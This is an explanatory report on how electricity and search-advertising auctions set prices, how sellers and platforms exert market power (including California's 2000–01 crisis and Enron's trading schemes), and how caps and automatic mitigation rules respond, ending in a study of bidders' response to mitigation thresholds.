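# Market rules for automated bidders in electricity and advertising auctions

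## How the two auctions work and where a bidder can do harm

Power stations sell wholesale electricity by auction, and search engines and websites sell advertising space the same way. A power auction typically runs every few minutes, and an advertising auction every time somebody types a search or loads a page. No person could attend to each one, so software has taken over much of the bidding. An autobidder is software that sets or changes bids with little or no human intervention. A bid is a price and a quantity that a buyer or seller submits to an auction (American power markets call a seller's bid an offer).

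A power company's bids can raise the price that a whole region pays, and an advertising platform can tilt an auction in its own favour. For nearly thirty years, auction operators, regulators and courts have written rules against such conduct, and bidders and platforms have found ways round many of them. That record has a new use now that AI agents (systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal by taking actions) have begun to buy, sell and negotiate.

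### How a power auction sets one price

Australia's National Electricity Market covers five regions in the east and south of the country. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the auction. For each generating unit, the owner submits ten prices, called price bands, and the quantity in megawatts (MW) offered at each. The prices lock at 12.30 pm the day before. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) states in its *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) that the owner may still move quantities between bands until dispatch, when AEMO tells each plant how much to produce. Such a change to a submitted bid is called a rebid.

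The bands must lie between a floor and a cap. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, adjusts the cap each year. The cap has been A$23,200 per megawatt-hour (MWh) since July 2026. The floor is −A$1,000 per MWh, and the AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 RSSR* (2026), a review of the market's price limits, recommended keeping it. Sellers do bid below zero. For example, the owner of a coal unit that is expensive to stop and restart may pay to keep it running for a few hours.

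Every five minutes AEMO builds a bid stack, adding bids from the cheapest up until they cover demand. The last bid added sets the clearing price, and every seller in the stack receives that price, including sellers that asked for far less.

Suppose a region with six plants needs 900 MW for the next five minutes and cannot import power. For simplicity, each plant uses a single price band, set at its running cost.

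| Plant | Owner | Quantity (MW) | Price (A$/MWh) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | Company B | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| New coal plant | Company A | 400 | 40 | 700 |
| Biomass plant | Company C | 50 | 50 | 750 |
| Old coal plant | Company A | 250 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Gas plant | Company D | 300 | 90 | 1,300 |
| Diesel plant | Company E | 200 | 300 | 1,500 |

AEMO accepts all 750 MW offered by the wind farm, the new coal plant and the biomass plant, and takes the remaining 150 MW from the old coal plant. The clearing price is A$60. The new coal plant earns A$20 per MWh over its running cost, or A$8,000 an hour.

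Paying every seller the same price gives a small seller a reason to bid its true cost, an argument set out in AEMC staff research. The biomass plant, for example, bids its cost of A$50, sells its power at A$60 and makes A$10 on each MWh. Had its owner bid A$70, AEMO would have taken another 50 MW from the old coal plant, the price would have stayed at A$60, and the biomass plant would have stood idle. If each seller instead received its own bid, the owner would have to guess the highest price that still wins, and the AEMC's staff think that gives competitors a stronger reason to collude. Their argument holds only if no seller can predict or fix the others' bids. It also assumes a small seller, and many sellers are large.

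### How a seller gains by selling less

If Company A, which owns both coal plants, keeps the old one out of the auction, AEMO has to fill the last 150 MW from the gas plant, and the clearing price rises from A$60 to A$90. Company A loses no profit on the old plant, which was only covering its costs, and the new plant makes a profit of A$50 per MWh. Company A's hourly profit rises from A$8,000 to A$20,000. Buyers pay A$27,000 an hour more. Of that, A$12,000 goes to Company A, A$10,500 goes to the owners of the wind and biomass plants, who did nothing to raise the price, and A$4,500 covers the extra cost of burning gas when cheaper coal was available.

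This is withholding, which means keeping capacity out of the market, or pricing it too high to be used, to raise the price of the rest. An owner with only the old coal plant would gain nothing by shutting it, because all the profit from doing so comes from the other plant.

Shutting a plant is also a crude way to raise the price. Company A could instead bid the old coal plant at A$89, a dollar under the gas plant, and make A$23,950 an hour, since it would still sell the 150 MW. If it guesses wrong and Company D has bid A$85, the old plant sells nothing, but the new plant still makes A$18,000 at the A$85 clearing price, which limits the risk of bidding high.

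Market power is the ability to profit by moving the price away from the competitive level. It is greatest for a pivotal supplier, a seller without whose capacity the market cannot meet demand. In the example, the other companies have 850 MW between them and the region needs 900, so AEMO must take at least 50 MW from Company A at whatever price it bids, up to the cap. If Company A bids everything at the cap, it sells only those 50 MW, but at A$23,200 per MWh it makes about A$96,500 in five minutes, compared with about A$670 when it bid honestly.

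The AER runs this check on real data and counts a company as pivotal when demand exceeds the capacity of all other suppliers, including imports. Queensland's largest generator, Stanwell, was pivotal 11% of the time in 2024–25, down from 27% two years earlier, before a large power station came back from a long breakdown and new plants opened. Queensland's largest supplier was pivotal 70% of the time at 6.30 pm, when the sun was down and demand was high, but only 1% of the time at noon. South Australia's largest supplier was pivotal in only 0.2% of intervals.

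A pivotal company still needs a motive to withhold power. Many large Australian generators also sell power to households, and they buy that power at the clearing price. If Company A had customers using 400 MW, the higher price would add A$12,000 to the cost of supplying them, cancelling its gain from withholding. With customers using 250 MW, it would keep A$4,500 of the gain. Contracts that fix the price in advance also weaken the motive, though the AER adds that a company may in theory accept losses today if high prices raise the price of the contracts it signs next year.

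Withholding is hard to prove because a high bid can have other explanations. A coal plant's owner may not want to run it at midday, when solar power floods the market, or a hydro plant's owner may be saving water. For coal, the AER flags capacity priced more than A$50 above its estimated running cost. That test does not work for batteries, because the cost of selling now is mostly what the battery could have earned by selling later. The AER instead measured how much capacity each battery's owner had priced below the eventual clearing price. In New South Wales in 2025, when supply was tightest, batteries whose owners had no other plants offered 60% of their capacity below that price, while batteries in larger portfolios offered 35%. The coal example would lead us to expect such a gap, but the comparison covers only two standalone batteries and five others, and the difference was less evident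 in Queensland and South Australia. The AER found no sign of sustained market power across the market, but it suspected that market conditions did not fully explain some companies' bids.

### How a search ad auction ranks and charges

In an ad auction the bidders are buyers. When somebody searches for running shoes, for example, three shops might compete for two ad slots, each bidding an amount per click. The search engine earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it ranks the shops by bid multiplied by quality, where quality is largely its own estimate of how likely a click is.

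| Shop | Bid per click | Quality (estimated click rate) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $3.00 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Birch | $4.00 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Cedar | $2.00 | 6% | 0.12 |

Ash gets the top slot and Birch the lower one. Under a first-price rule, each would pay its own bid, $3.00 and $4.00. Under a second-price rule, a winner pays only the amount needed to beat the runner-up. Search engines extended that rule to several slots by creating the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays about the least needed to keep its position. Ash has to match Birch's score of 0.20, so it pays 0.20 divided by 8%, or $2.50. Birch has to match Cedar's score of 0.12, so it pays 0.12 divided by 5%, or $2.40.

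A first-price rule pushes buyers to bid less than a click is worth to them and to guess how much less. A second-price rule removes the guessing when there is a single slot, but the generalised version, for several slots, brings some of it back. Suppose a click is worth $3.00 to Ash, and the top slot brings 100 clicks while the lower one brings 80. In the top slot, Ash pays $2.50 a click and makes $50. If it cuts its bid to $2.40, it drops to the lower slot, pays $1.50 a click and makes $120. Buyers therefore have something to calculate under either rule, and software is good at calculating it. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), records that Google moved its ad exchange, a marketplace for space on other companies' websites, to first-price auctions in 2019.

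The auctioneer may also set a reserve price, the least it will accept. A reserve of $2.75 would shut Cedar out and raise the price for both Ash and Birch to $2.75. A soft reserve doesn't have to shut anyone out, but it lets the auctioneer raise the winner's price after it knows who won.

### An auctioneer with a stake in the price

One shop among thousands can do little damage in this auction, but the search engine can do a lot, because it collects the payments and also supplies one of the numbers that determine them. Suppose it raises its estimate of Cedar's quality from 6% to 8%. Cedar's score rises to 0.16 and the ranking stays the same. Birch now pays $3.20 a click instead of $2.40, although nobody has changed a bid. The search engine may have revised its estimate honestly, but Birch cannot tell because it cannot see Cedar's score.

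AEMO owns no power stations and takes no cut of the clearing price. The AEMC writes its rules and the AER enforces them. AEMO publishes the network limits it uses to clear the market. According to AEMC staff, it also gives outsiders access, for a fee, to an offline version of the market-clearing program, so they can test how a different bid would have turned out. In search advertising, Google sets the rules, runs the auction, collects the payments and reports the results to advertisers afterwards.

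The ad platform often places the advertiser's bids too. The advertiser sets a goal, such as the most sales possible, along with a budget or a target constraint (a limit on the average cost per sale), and the autobidder turns these into a separate bid for every search. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the autobidder may belong to an outside firm or to the platform. When the platform owns it, the seller of the ads also chooses the buyer's bids.

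In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had used monopoly power to charge more than competitive prices for search text ads. Mark Israel's slides from the case, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the court's further finding that advertisers were getting less information about the searches behind their ads. Advertisers could also no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google shows an ad on searches that resemble the advertiser's chosen words.

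### Who places the bids now

The exact share of automated bids is unknown in both markets. Australian electricity bids don't show whether a program or a person made them. SEC Energy's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission from a state-owned company in Victoria, supports adding "AB" to the code on each automated bid.

Automated bidding in Australia's electricity market has almost certainly grown. Sellers made 5.4 million rebids in 2020 and 73 million in 2025, the AER found, and batteries accounted for 73% of all energy bids in 2025. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) attributes the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable and battery plants to auto-bidding. However, bid counts overstate the share of power that software controls, because batteries still supply a small share of the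 electricity and a trader who shifts a large coal unit from one band to another adds only one rebid to the total.

People mostly decide what the software should aim for. Neoen's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a battery owner's submission, describes companies that set and change objectives and constraints while the system optimises, checks and submits the bids. At other times, it says, the same tools only fill in minor fields of a bid that a trader has written. In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, a guest article, Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power argues that every large battery uses a bidding platform but that the owner still applies its own strategy. Both accounts come from inside the industry. But the AEMC's staff had heard of bidding teams with several people by day and a single trader, or nobody, overnight, which they call a breach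 of the rules. The AER holds the market participant responsible for a bid whether a person or software wrote it.

The evidence for advertising is thinner. *AI in Google Ads* (Coussons, 2026), a marketing agency's compilation and so a weak source, reports that no public figure exists for the share of spending in AI-managed campaigns. It cites a study of 24,702 campaigns in which 51% of advertisers gave more than half their budget to Performance Max, a heavily automated Google product. In a survey of 1,306 practitioners, 78% still used exact-match keywords, which tie an ad closely to the searches the advertiser picked. Neither sample represents the whole market. Advertisers still choose the goal, budget and target, and they supply the sales data that the software learns from.

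### Six kinds of rule

Most of the rules that authorities have tried fall into six families. A bid cap is the highest price a bid may name, and in most power markets it also limits the clearing price. Without one, Company A could have asked any price for its 50 MW. Under mitigation, the operator replaces a bid that fails a market power test with an estimate of the seller's cost, so it would replace the old coal plant's A$89 bid with about A$60. A circuit breaker limits prices or suspends trading once prices cross a preset threshold. The AEMC has set Australia's threshold at a seven-day running total of A$2,225,900, which prices would reach after about eight hours at the cap. A conduct rule forbids conduct such as submitting a misleading bid, whatever the resulting price. A disclosure rule requires a bidder or an auctioneer to hand over information, such as the reason for a rebid or the searches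 on which an ad appeared. An audit lets someone outside the firm check its records, software or results against its claims.

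## 1998 to 2001: bid caps and the California electricity crisis

A bid cap changes how much a seller gains by holding back power, as the example region from the previous section shows.

Company A's rivals can supply only 850 of the 900 MW the region needs. Company A has three plans worth considering. It can bid all its capacity at the cap and sell only the remaining 50 MW, bid a dollar under the diesel plant's A$300 and sell 250 MW, or bid a dollar under the gas plant's A$90 and sell 550 MW. Which plan earns the most depends on the cap.

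| Cap (A$/MWh) | Company A's best bid (A$/MWh) | Company A sells (MW) | Company A's profit per hour (A$) | Buyers pay per hour (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,200 | 23,200 | 50 | 1,158,000 | 20,880,000 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 250 | 64,750 | 269,100 |
| 100 | 89 | 550 | 23,950 | 80,100 |

Under the A$1,000 cap, Company A could bid at the cap, but selling 50 MW at that price would make only A$48,000 an hour. It makes more by undercutting the diesel plant, so the price settles at A$299. Any cap between A$300 and A$1,335 has the same result. Under the A$100 cap, the price is A$89, still above the A$60 that honest bids would have produced.

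### What a low cap costs

The diesel plant costs A$300 per MWh to run, so under a cap of A$100 per MWh its owner leaves it off. The other plants can supply up to 1,300 MW, which is enough when demand is 900 MW. If demand rises to 1,400 MW, the operator must either cut off some customers or buy the diesel plant's power outside the auction at a price above the cap.

A low cap also affects which plants companies build. Suppose a diesel plant costs A$300 per MWh to run, operates only when power is scarce, and must earn A$100,000 a year per MW of capacity to repay its construction. At a price of A$23,200, it earns A$22,900 per MWh above its running cost and needs fewer than five such hours a year. With a cap of A$1,000, it needs 143. If the region is short of power for only 20 hours a year, nobody builds the plant under the lower cap. Economists call this revenue shortfall "missing money", and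 several American markets fill it by paying plants separately for being available.

### California's three caps in one summer

California opened its wholesale market in April 1998. The California Power Exchange ran the main auction, a day ahead of delivery, and handled about 85% of the power. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ran the grid and a real-time auction, which covered the gap between the power scheduled and the power used. The utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants, and by July 1999 five companies each owned about 2,900 to 4,100 MW of that capacity. The state had frozen most retail prices, so households had no reason to use less power when the wholesale price rose. (Amounts from here on are in US dollars unless marked A$.)

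CAISO capped prices only in its own auctions, and its real-time auction handled less than 5% of the state's energy. But the cap also limited prices in the main day-ahead auction, because no buyer would pay more than $250 there if it could wait and pay at most $250 in real time. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) describes this effect and puts the cap at $250 in the late summers of 1998 and 1999. The cap was $750 by June 2000. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) reports that it fell to $500 on 1 July and $250 on 7 August.

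Lowering the cap did not bring the average price down. Borenstein and colleagues report a day-ahead average of $120 per MWh in June, $106 in July and $166 in August, when the cap fell to its lowest level. Rising fuel costs explain part of the August figure. A cap also cuts only the highest prices and does little in the many hours when sellers can hold the price just below it.

San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) was the only large utility whose retail freeze had ended, so its customers were paying these prices. In August it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most wholesale power prices in the United States, to bar every seller in California's auctions from bidding above $250. SDG&E showed that the day-ahead price in Southern California had reached $250 in 167 hours of June and July 2000, and in no hours of the same months in 1999.

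FERC refused SDG&E's request in its *Order Initiating Hearing Proceedings to Investigate Justness and Reasonableness of Rates* (2000). The law required evidence that existing prices were unreasonable and that the new ones would be reasonable, and SDG&E had not documented any case of a seller using market power during a shortage. FERC let CAISO keep its $250 limit, which it treated as a buyer's decision about the most it would pay.

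CAISO's $250 limit on what it would pay did not apply to the last-minute purchases it had to make outside the auction when too little power was available at that price. FERC noted that sellers knew CAISO had no choice but to buy. Such purchases were a growing risk because companies left so much power unscheduled that in some hours the real-time market met a quarter of the state's needs. Commissioner William Massey dissented and wanted to cap sellers' prices at $250 immediately, but he would have exempted emergency purchases from plants outside California to avoid blackouts.

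### Out of the state and back

Traders could exploit that gap by exporting Californian power and selling it back as imports. Suppose a trader buys 100 MWh in the day-ahead auction at $250 per MWh, sells it to a partner in Arizona and buys it back at $255. CAISO runs short the next afternoon and pays $400 for imports. The trader makes $14,500, and California pays $150 more per MWh for the same power.

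Critics called this "megawatt laundering". Traders at Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, called it "Ricochet". The company's lawyers described it in memos that became public in 2002. Electricity Forum's report on the memos also describes a simpler trade, in which Enron exported the power and sold it elsewhere for as much as $1,900.

CAISO could not see what exported power had sold for, so to estimate how often the trade was profitable, its analysts compared prices at neighbouring trading hubs with its own. From May to October 2000, the outside prices followed California's closely, rarely exceeded them, and fell each time CAISO lowered its cap. Emergency imports also rarely cost more than the cap. That changed in late November, when natural gas passed $20 per million British thermal units (Btu). A typical gas plant burns about ten million Btu per MWh, so its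 fuel alone cost around $200 per MWh, and an older plant could lose money at the $250 cap. With the cap so close to sellers' costs, CAISO had to pay more than the cap to get enough imports, which made the cap easy to evade.

The other Enron schemes in the memos earned much less than their reputation suggests. In one, the company collected payments for relieving congested power lines by scheduling exports and later cancelling them. It made $54,000 on three days in June and July 2000, CAISO banned the practice on 21 July, and nobody repeated it. In "Death Star", a trader scheduled power to flow in a loop back to its starting point. CAISO found that schedules possibly fitting this pattern earned all traders a total of $14.4 million between 1998 and 2002, including about $2.8 million for Enron, but it could not tell which were genuine deliveries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cal-ISO Says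 Enron Didn't Force Blackouts*, CAISO concluded that Enron's strategies had probably raised prices but had not caused the blackouts, which it blamed on limited supply and grid bottlenecks.

### From a soft cap to a regional one

On 14 December 2000 the US Department of Energy ordered generators to supply California whenever CAISO could not buy enough power. A day later FERC replaced the hard cap with a soft cap of $150. Under a soft cap, sellers may bid above the cap, but those bids can't set the clearing price. A seller whose higher bid is accepted is paid that bid and may have to justify it, while sellers who bid at or below the cap receive at most $150. If CAISO needed 5,000 MW and the last 100 MW cost $400, buyers would pay $2 million an hour in an ordinary auction, but $775,000 under the soft cap if the other 4,900 MW were paid $150.

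Sellers could inflate the costs they used to justify their bids. A gas plant's main cost is gas, and a trader's cost is whatever it paid for the power, which a round trip through Arizona could raise. In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), FERC's staff reported that Reliant, which owned plants in California, had bought and sold gas in rapid bursts at a trading point on the state's border. They estimated that this raised the price there by $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000. Five large trading companies admitted that their employees had sent false prices to the publications that compile gas price indices. The staff added that gas buyers had little reason to resist a high price when they could pass it on in the price of electricity.

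The utilities could not pass their costs on to customers. The Power Exchange stopped trading in January 2001, and Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the state's two largest utilities, filed for bankruptcy in April.

FERC closed the border gap in June 2001. *Commission Extends California Price Mitigation Plan for Spot Markets to All Hours* (FERC, 2001) describes the measures, which applied to short-term sales in 11 western states. When California's spare capacity fell below 7%, the running cost of the most expensive gas plant that California needed set the price limit for the whole region. At other times the limit was 85% of the highest hourly price in the latest shortage. A generator could charge more if it proved its costs, but a trader could not, so traders no longer profited from routing power through Arizona and back. Generators also had to offer any spare output for sale, so they could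 not shut a plant just to raise the price. One remaining flaw was that FERC calculated the gas plant's cost from prices in Gas Daily, one of the publications to which traders had been sending false reports.

According to FERC's own chronology of the crisis, prices never reached these limits. The limits may still have helped lower prices, since a seller gains less by withholding power when it knows that the price can't rise far. But wholesale prices had already begun to fall before June, and California had cut its reliance on short-term purchases at peak times from nearly 100% to about 20% since December, mostly by signing longer contracts. Fixed-price contracts weaken the motive to withhold, so they probably caused much of the decline.

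### How much of the bill was market power

Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 (June to October) to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Gas and pollution permits had become more expensive, so higher prices alone did not show that sellers had used market power. Borenstein and colleagues worked out what power would have cost in each hour if no generator had tried to influence the price, and compared that cost with what buyers paid.

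They began with the demand in a given hour and subtracted the output of nuclear, wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal plants. They also subtracted imports, after reducing them slightly because a lower price would have attracted fewer. The state's gas-fired plants had to supply the rest. The researchers ranked these plants by running cost, calculated from each plant's fuel efficiency, the price of gas, maintenance and, around Los Angeles, pollution permits. To account for random breakdowns, they drew 100 random sets of broken plants for each hour. The competitive price was the cost of the last plant needed, averaged over the 100 draws.

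| Summer spending (June to October), $ million | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the power competitively | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Profit that cheap plants would earn in a competitive market | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Extra paid because of market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |

Several choices in the method push the estimate down. For example, the researchers assumed that sellers outside California bid their true costs, and where their model put the competitive price above the actual one, they counted the difference as negative market power. The results also follow the pattern that economics predicts. In the winters and springs of 1998–99 and 1999–2000, when demand was low and rivers were full, the estimated extra due to market power was about 2% of spending, too small to distinguish from zero. If the model had left out a cost, a gap between actual and competitive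 prices would have appeared in those months too.

The method has limits because it measures every departure from the competitive price, including those caused by confusion or bad rules. The data end in October 2000, before the worst months. All three authors had sat on boards or committees that oversaw the market they were judging.

### The case for scarcity and bad policy

Many people blamed the crisis on a shortage and on the state's own rules. FERC's staff concluded in 2003 that "significant supply shortfalls and a fatally flawed market design" were the root causes, and that manipulation would have failed in a healthy market. A dry year had cut the hydroelectric power that the Pacific Northwest could sell to California, and few companies had built new plants while demand grew. The state had steered its utilities into buying at short-term prices. Morgan Stanley said in a filing, which FERC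 cited in August 2000, that SDG&E could still have locked in power for less than $60 per MWh. Commissioner Curt Hébert argued that price caps, and even the distant threat of refunds, would scare off the investors California needed.

Borenstein and colleagues agree with much of this. They calculate that even a perfectly competitive market would have cost more than three times as much in the summer of 2000 as in the summer of 1998. Between the late summers of 1999 and 2000, imports fell by nearly half while total demand rose by 6%, and the state's gas plants had to produce about 10,000 MW on average, up from 5,700. At any given level of demand on those plants, sellers' percentage markup was about the same in all three years, but the shortage gave them many more hours in which buyers could not do without them, and higher fuel costs made the same percentage worth more dollars. Scarcity explains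 why sellers could charge so much, but the money they collected above their costs still came from market power. On investment, they answer that high prices caused by withholding can attract new plants to a region whose existing plants would suffice if their owners ran them.

California was a net exporter of power in only 17 of the 22,681 hours that Borenstein and colleagues studied. Some defenders of the generators argued that high prices in California were fair because the generators could have sold their power for more in other states, but if prices there had been higher, power would have flowed out of California.

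Falk, a consultant writing in 2002, and the Cato Institute defended Enron's strategies as mostly arbitrage, which means buying power where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Arbitrage normally moves power to where people need it most. But the Cato Institute conceded that companies had manufactured some of the price gaps, and FERC's staff found that many of the trades broke the market's rules against gaming. The 59% estimate does not depend on who is right about Enron, because it compares prices with generators' costs. In 2003 FERC approved a $13.8 million settlement with Reliant over two days of physical withholding, the kind of case it had lacked in August 2000.

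### Caps since the crisis

In 2002 FERC put a soft cap on short-term sales between companies across the West, at $250 and later at $1,000. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a surge of sales above the cap during the heatwaves of 2020 to 2022, and many filings in which sellers tried to justify them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not order refunds on such sales until it had applied a stricter test that protects negotiated contracts. FERC abolished the cap in February 2026 and let one trader, Macquarie, recover the refunds it had already paid. The commissioners thought the filings were a burden with little benefit because the West now has more organised auctions and FERC can monitor trading itself. FERC's surveillance staff now screen power flows into and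 out of California for manipulative trades such as Ricochet.

FERC's Order 831 (2016) lets any seller in the organised US markets bid up to $1,000 per MWh. A seller with higher costs may bid up to those costs once the operator has verified them, but no bid above $2,000 can set the clearing price. This two-level cap addresses the problem of November 2000, when gas became so expensive that a fixed cap fell close to the cost of running a plant. US operators can keep the cap above ordinary costs partly because they also replace suspicious bids automatically.

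Australia relies on a high cap instead. It pays most plants only for the energy they sell, so they have to recover their fixed costs when supply is scarce. The cap was A$20,300 per megawatt-hour in 2025–26 and has since risen. A circuit breaker applies when high prices persist.

Any published cap also gives sellers a number they can all see. Knittel and Stango (2003) found that American credit card companies' prices tended to drift towards legal ceilings set above the competitive level. Each company could use the ceiling to predict where the others were likely to end up. AEMC staff cite the study as an example of tacit collusion, in which prices stay high without any agreement.

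The same could happen in a power auction, but a price at the cap does not prove it. A pivotal supplier such as Company A bids at the cap even if it expects no cooperation from its rivals. In the winters before the crisis, the cap in California's auctions was well above the competitive price, yet prices stayed close to cost, which is some evidence against the worry. However, Borenstein and colleagues did not test for collusion, and the bidders had known each other for less than two years.

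## 2001 to 2026: replacing high electricity bids automatically

A single cap low enough to restrain the example region's coal plants would shut its diesel plant, so mitigation sets a separate limit for each plant. The limit depends on the plant's reference level, which is the operator's estimate of what the plant would bid under competition. The operator's software checks bids before it clears the auction and lowers any that fail.

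The first automatic system began in New York in 1999, according to *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025). Other operators followed after the California crisis, and six in the US now use some version of such a system. The New York and New England operators look at how high a bid is and how far it moves the price. PJM, the largest US power market, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois, looks at who else could supply the power.

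### Conduct and impact in New England and New York

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, first checks whether a seller is pivotal. It adds up all the power on offer and subtracts demand and reserves. A seller that offers more than the remainder is pivotal, and its bids go on to a conduct test.

A bid fails the conduct test if any of its prices exceeds the plant's reference level by more than 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. The $100 limit applies to any plant with a reference level above about $33. Prices under $25 are exempt.

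Bids that fail go on to an impact test. The software calculates the clearing price twice, once with the bids as submitted and once with the failing bids cut to their reference levels. If the first price is higher by more than 200% or $100, whichever is lower, the operator uses the reference levels in the real auction. They replace every price in the plant's bid, including the start-up fee, until the seller has gone a full hour without being pivotal.

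Where a congested power line limits imports into an area, ISO New England skips the pivotal check and narrows both margins to 50% or $25. When it orders a plant to run for local reliability, the plant's total cost of running at minimum output may exceed the reference figure by at most 10%, and there is no impact test.

New York runs its conduct test when the lines into an area are congested, and it treats New York City as always congested. The margin over the reference level depends on how often congestion occurs:

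margin = 2% × average price × 8,760 ÷ congested hours in the year

Fusar Bassini and colleagues calculate a margin of $35.58 for the state's Capital area, which had 187 congested hours and an average price of $37.98 in 2018. If a seller added that much to the price in all 187 hours, the area's average price for the year would rise by 2%, the limit the formula is designed to set. With 1,000 congested hours, the margin would fall to $6.65.

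### PJM's three pivotal suppliers

A seller that is not pivotal on its own may still be one of a few large companies that buyers can't do without, and those companies may keep prices high without any agreement. PJM's test covers that case. When a congested line leaves an area dependent on nearby plants, PJM calculates a score for each seller there:

score = (total supply − supply of the two largest other sellers − the seller's own supply) ÷ demand

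If a seller scores 1 or less, it fails, and PJM uses the lower of the seller's market bid and cost-based bid. The cost-based bid covers documented running costs plus a margin that has long been 10%. PJM does not check how high the market bid was or whether it moved the price.

### The same bids under both designs

Suppose the example region's prices are in US dollars and every reference level equals the plant's running cost. Demand is 900 MW. Company A owns both coal plants and tries four pairs of bids.

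| Company A asks (new coal, old coal) | Price with no test | New England, ordinary margins | New England, congested-area margins | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40, $60 (honest) | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| $40, $89 | $89 | $89 | $60 | $66 |
| $150, $170 | $150 | $150 | $60 | $66 |
| $299, $299 | $299 | $60 | $60 | $66 |

Under New England's ordinary rules, Company A is pivotal because it offers 650 MW and the region has only 600 MW to spare. Its bids of $150 and $170 are each $110 over the reference level, so both fail the conduct test. But they raise the price by only $90, from $60 to $150, which is too little to fail the impact test, so the software leaves them unchanged. Company A could push the price as high as $160 and make $30,000 an hour, compared with $8,000 from honest bids. At $161, the software would reset its bids, and it would make $8,000 again.

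In PJM, Company A scores 0.28 and fails, as does every other seller in the region. Even the owner of the 50 MW biomass plant, which cannot move the price, scores only 0.56. Failing does little harm as long as PJM's figure for the plant's cost is right. PJM's design therefore depends heavily on accurate costs, while New England's leaves enough slack that a moderate error in the reference level changes little.

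### Where reference levels come from

An operator can't see a plant's true cost, and the owner has a reason to overstate it. Operators therefore infer costs from the plant's past bids (Adelowo and Bohland, 2023). ISO New England takes the lower of the mean and the median of the plant's accepted bids over the previous 90 days, counting only days when the plant ran because it was cheap enough, and adjusts for fuel prices. If there are too few such bids, it uses the average price at the plant's location in the cheapest quarter of the hours when the plant ran.

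The third method is to add up costs. A gas plant that burns 9 million Btu per MWh, with gas at $9 per million Btu, and spends $4 per MWh on emission permits and $5 on maintenance has a reference level of $90 per MWh. ISO New England uses this figure whenever it is higher than the other two, and an owner can ask for it on any day. Owners who expect to pay more for gas than the operator has assumed may submit their own gas price, but they have five business days to support it with an invoice, a quote or a published price. An owner who fails to support a price for a period when it had market power can't submit its own gas prices for two months, or for six after a second failure.

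Past bids are easier to manipulate. Suppose a gas plant sets the price at $90 on most days. The old coal plant, which costs $60 to run, can bid $85 on those days and earn the same as before. After 90 days its reference level is $85, and its conduct limit in a shortage is $185, up from $160. Because the operator takes the lower of the mean and the median, the owner has to bid high more than half the time. The owner also loses profit on any day when the price falls between $60 and $85 and the plant stands idle.

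Reference levels are therefore accurate only if plants face competition on ordinary days. ISO New England's definition of a competitive day doesn't guarantee that competition, because it depends on whether the plant was cheap enough to run, not on whether its owner was pivotal.

### Sellers in the laboratory

Experiments with human bidders support this account. Shawhan, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *An experimental test of automatic mitigation of wholesale electricity prices*, tested a rule like New York's, which compared each plant's bid with the recent average of its accepted bids from periods without congestion. The rule kept prices close to cost when sellers had little market power in those uncongested periods. When sellers had a lot, they gradually raised prices well above cost despite the rule. The title of economist Michael Giberson's blog post about the study, *An Experimental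 Test of Automated Market Power Mitigation Finds the Procedures Work*, fits the first result better than the second.

Kiesling and Wilson (2007), in *An experimental analysis of the effects of automated mitigation procedures*, let participants choose how much capacity to build as well as what to bid. Markets with and without mitigation ended up with about the same capacity, which is some evidence against the fear, common during the California crisis, that limits on bids would discourage investment. But mitigation did not lower long-run prices, which depended mostly on how much new capacity the participants built. Participants also learned to manipulate the price that triggered mitigation.

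The two studies are compatible, since sellers in both could influence the benchmark and some did. Neither reproduces the scale of a real market, where a company may have years to learn the rule.

In *Agent-Based Simulation of an Automatic Mitigation Procedure*, Entriken and Wan tested such a rule on software bidders. They built profit-maximising programs that traded in a simple two-location market under the mitigation rule California was then proposing. The rule lowered prices in situations where they would otherwise have reached the cap. Fusar Bassini and colleagues report that the programs in that study bid right up to the threshold when they had information that the operator was testing them.

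### What real bidders did

New England's operator almost never replaces a bid for failing the ordinary tests. Sellers may be restraining their bids to avoid the penalty, or the margins may be too wide to constrain them. Fusar Bassini and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using hourly bids for individual plants from March 2018 to December 2019.

Their method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on the sharp line at which testing begins. In New England they scored each seller by dividing everyone else's supply by demand plus reserves. Sellers scoring below 1 are pivotal, but a seller at 0.99 has nearly the same market power as one at 1.01. If the seller at 0.99 bids noticeably lower, the threat of mitigation is the likely reason. The researchers compared each plant's highest bid on either side of the line, adjusting for its reference level and the price of gas. For New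 York they used congestion instead of the score.

| | New England | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in top bids, whole market | −$1.10 (standard error 0.66) | −$0.96 (standard error 2.03) |
| Bidders analysed | 74 | 75 |
| Bidders with a statistically significant change | 26 (35%) | 17 (23%) |
| Median change among those bidders | −$4.39 | −$8.64 |

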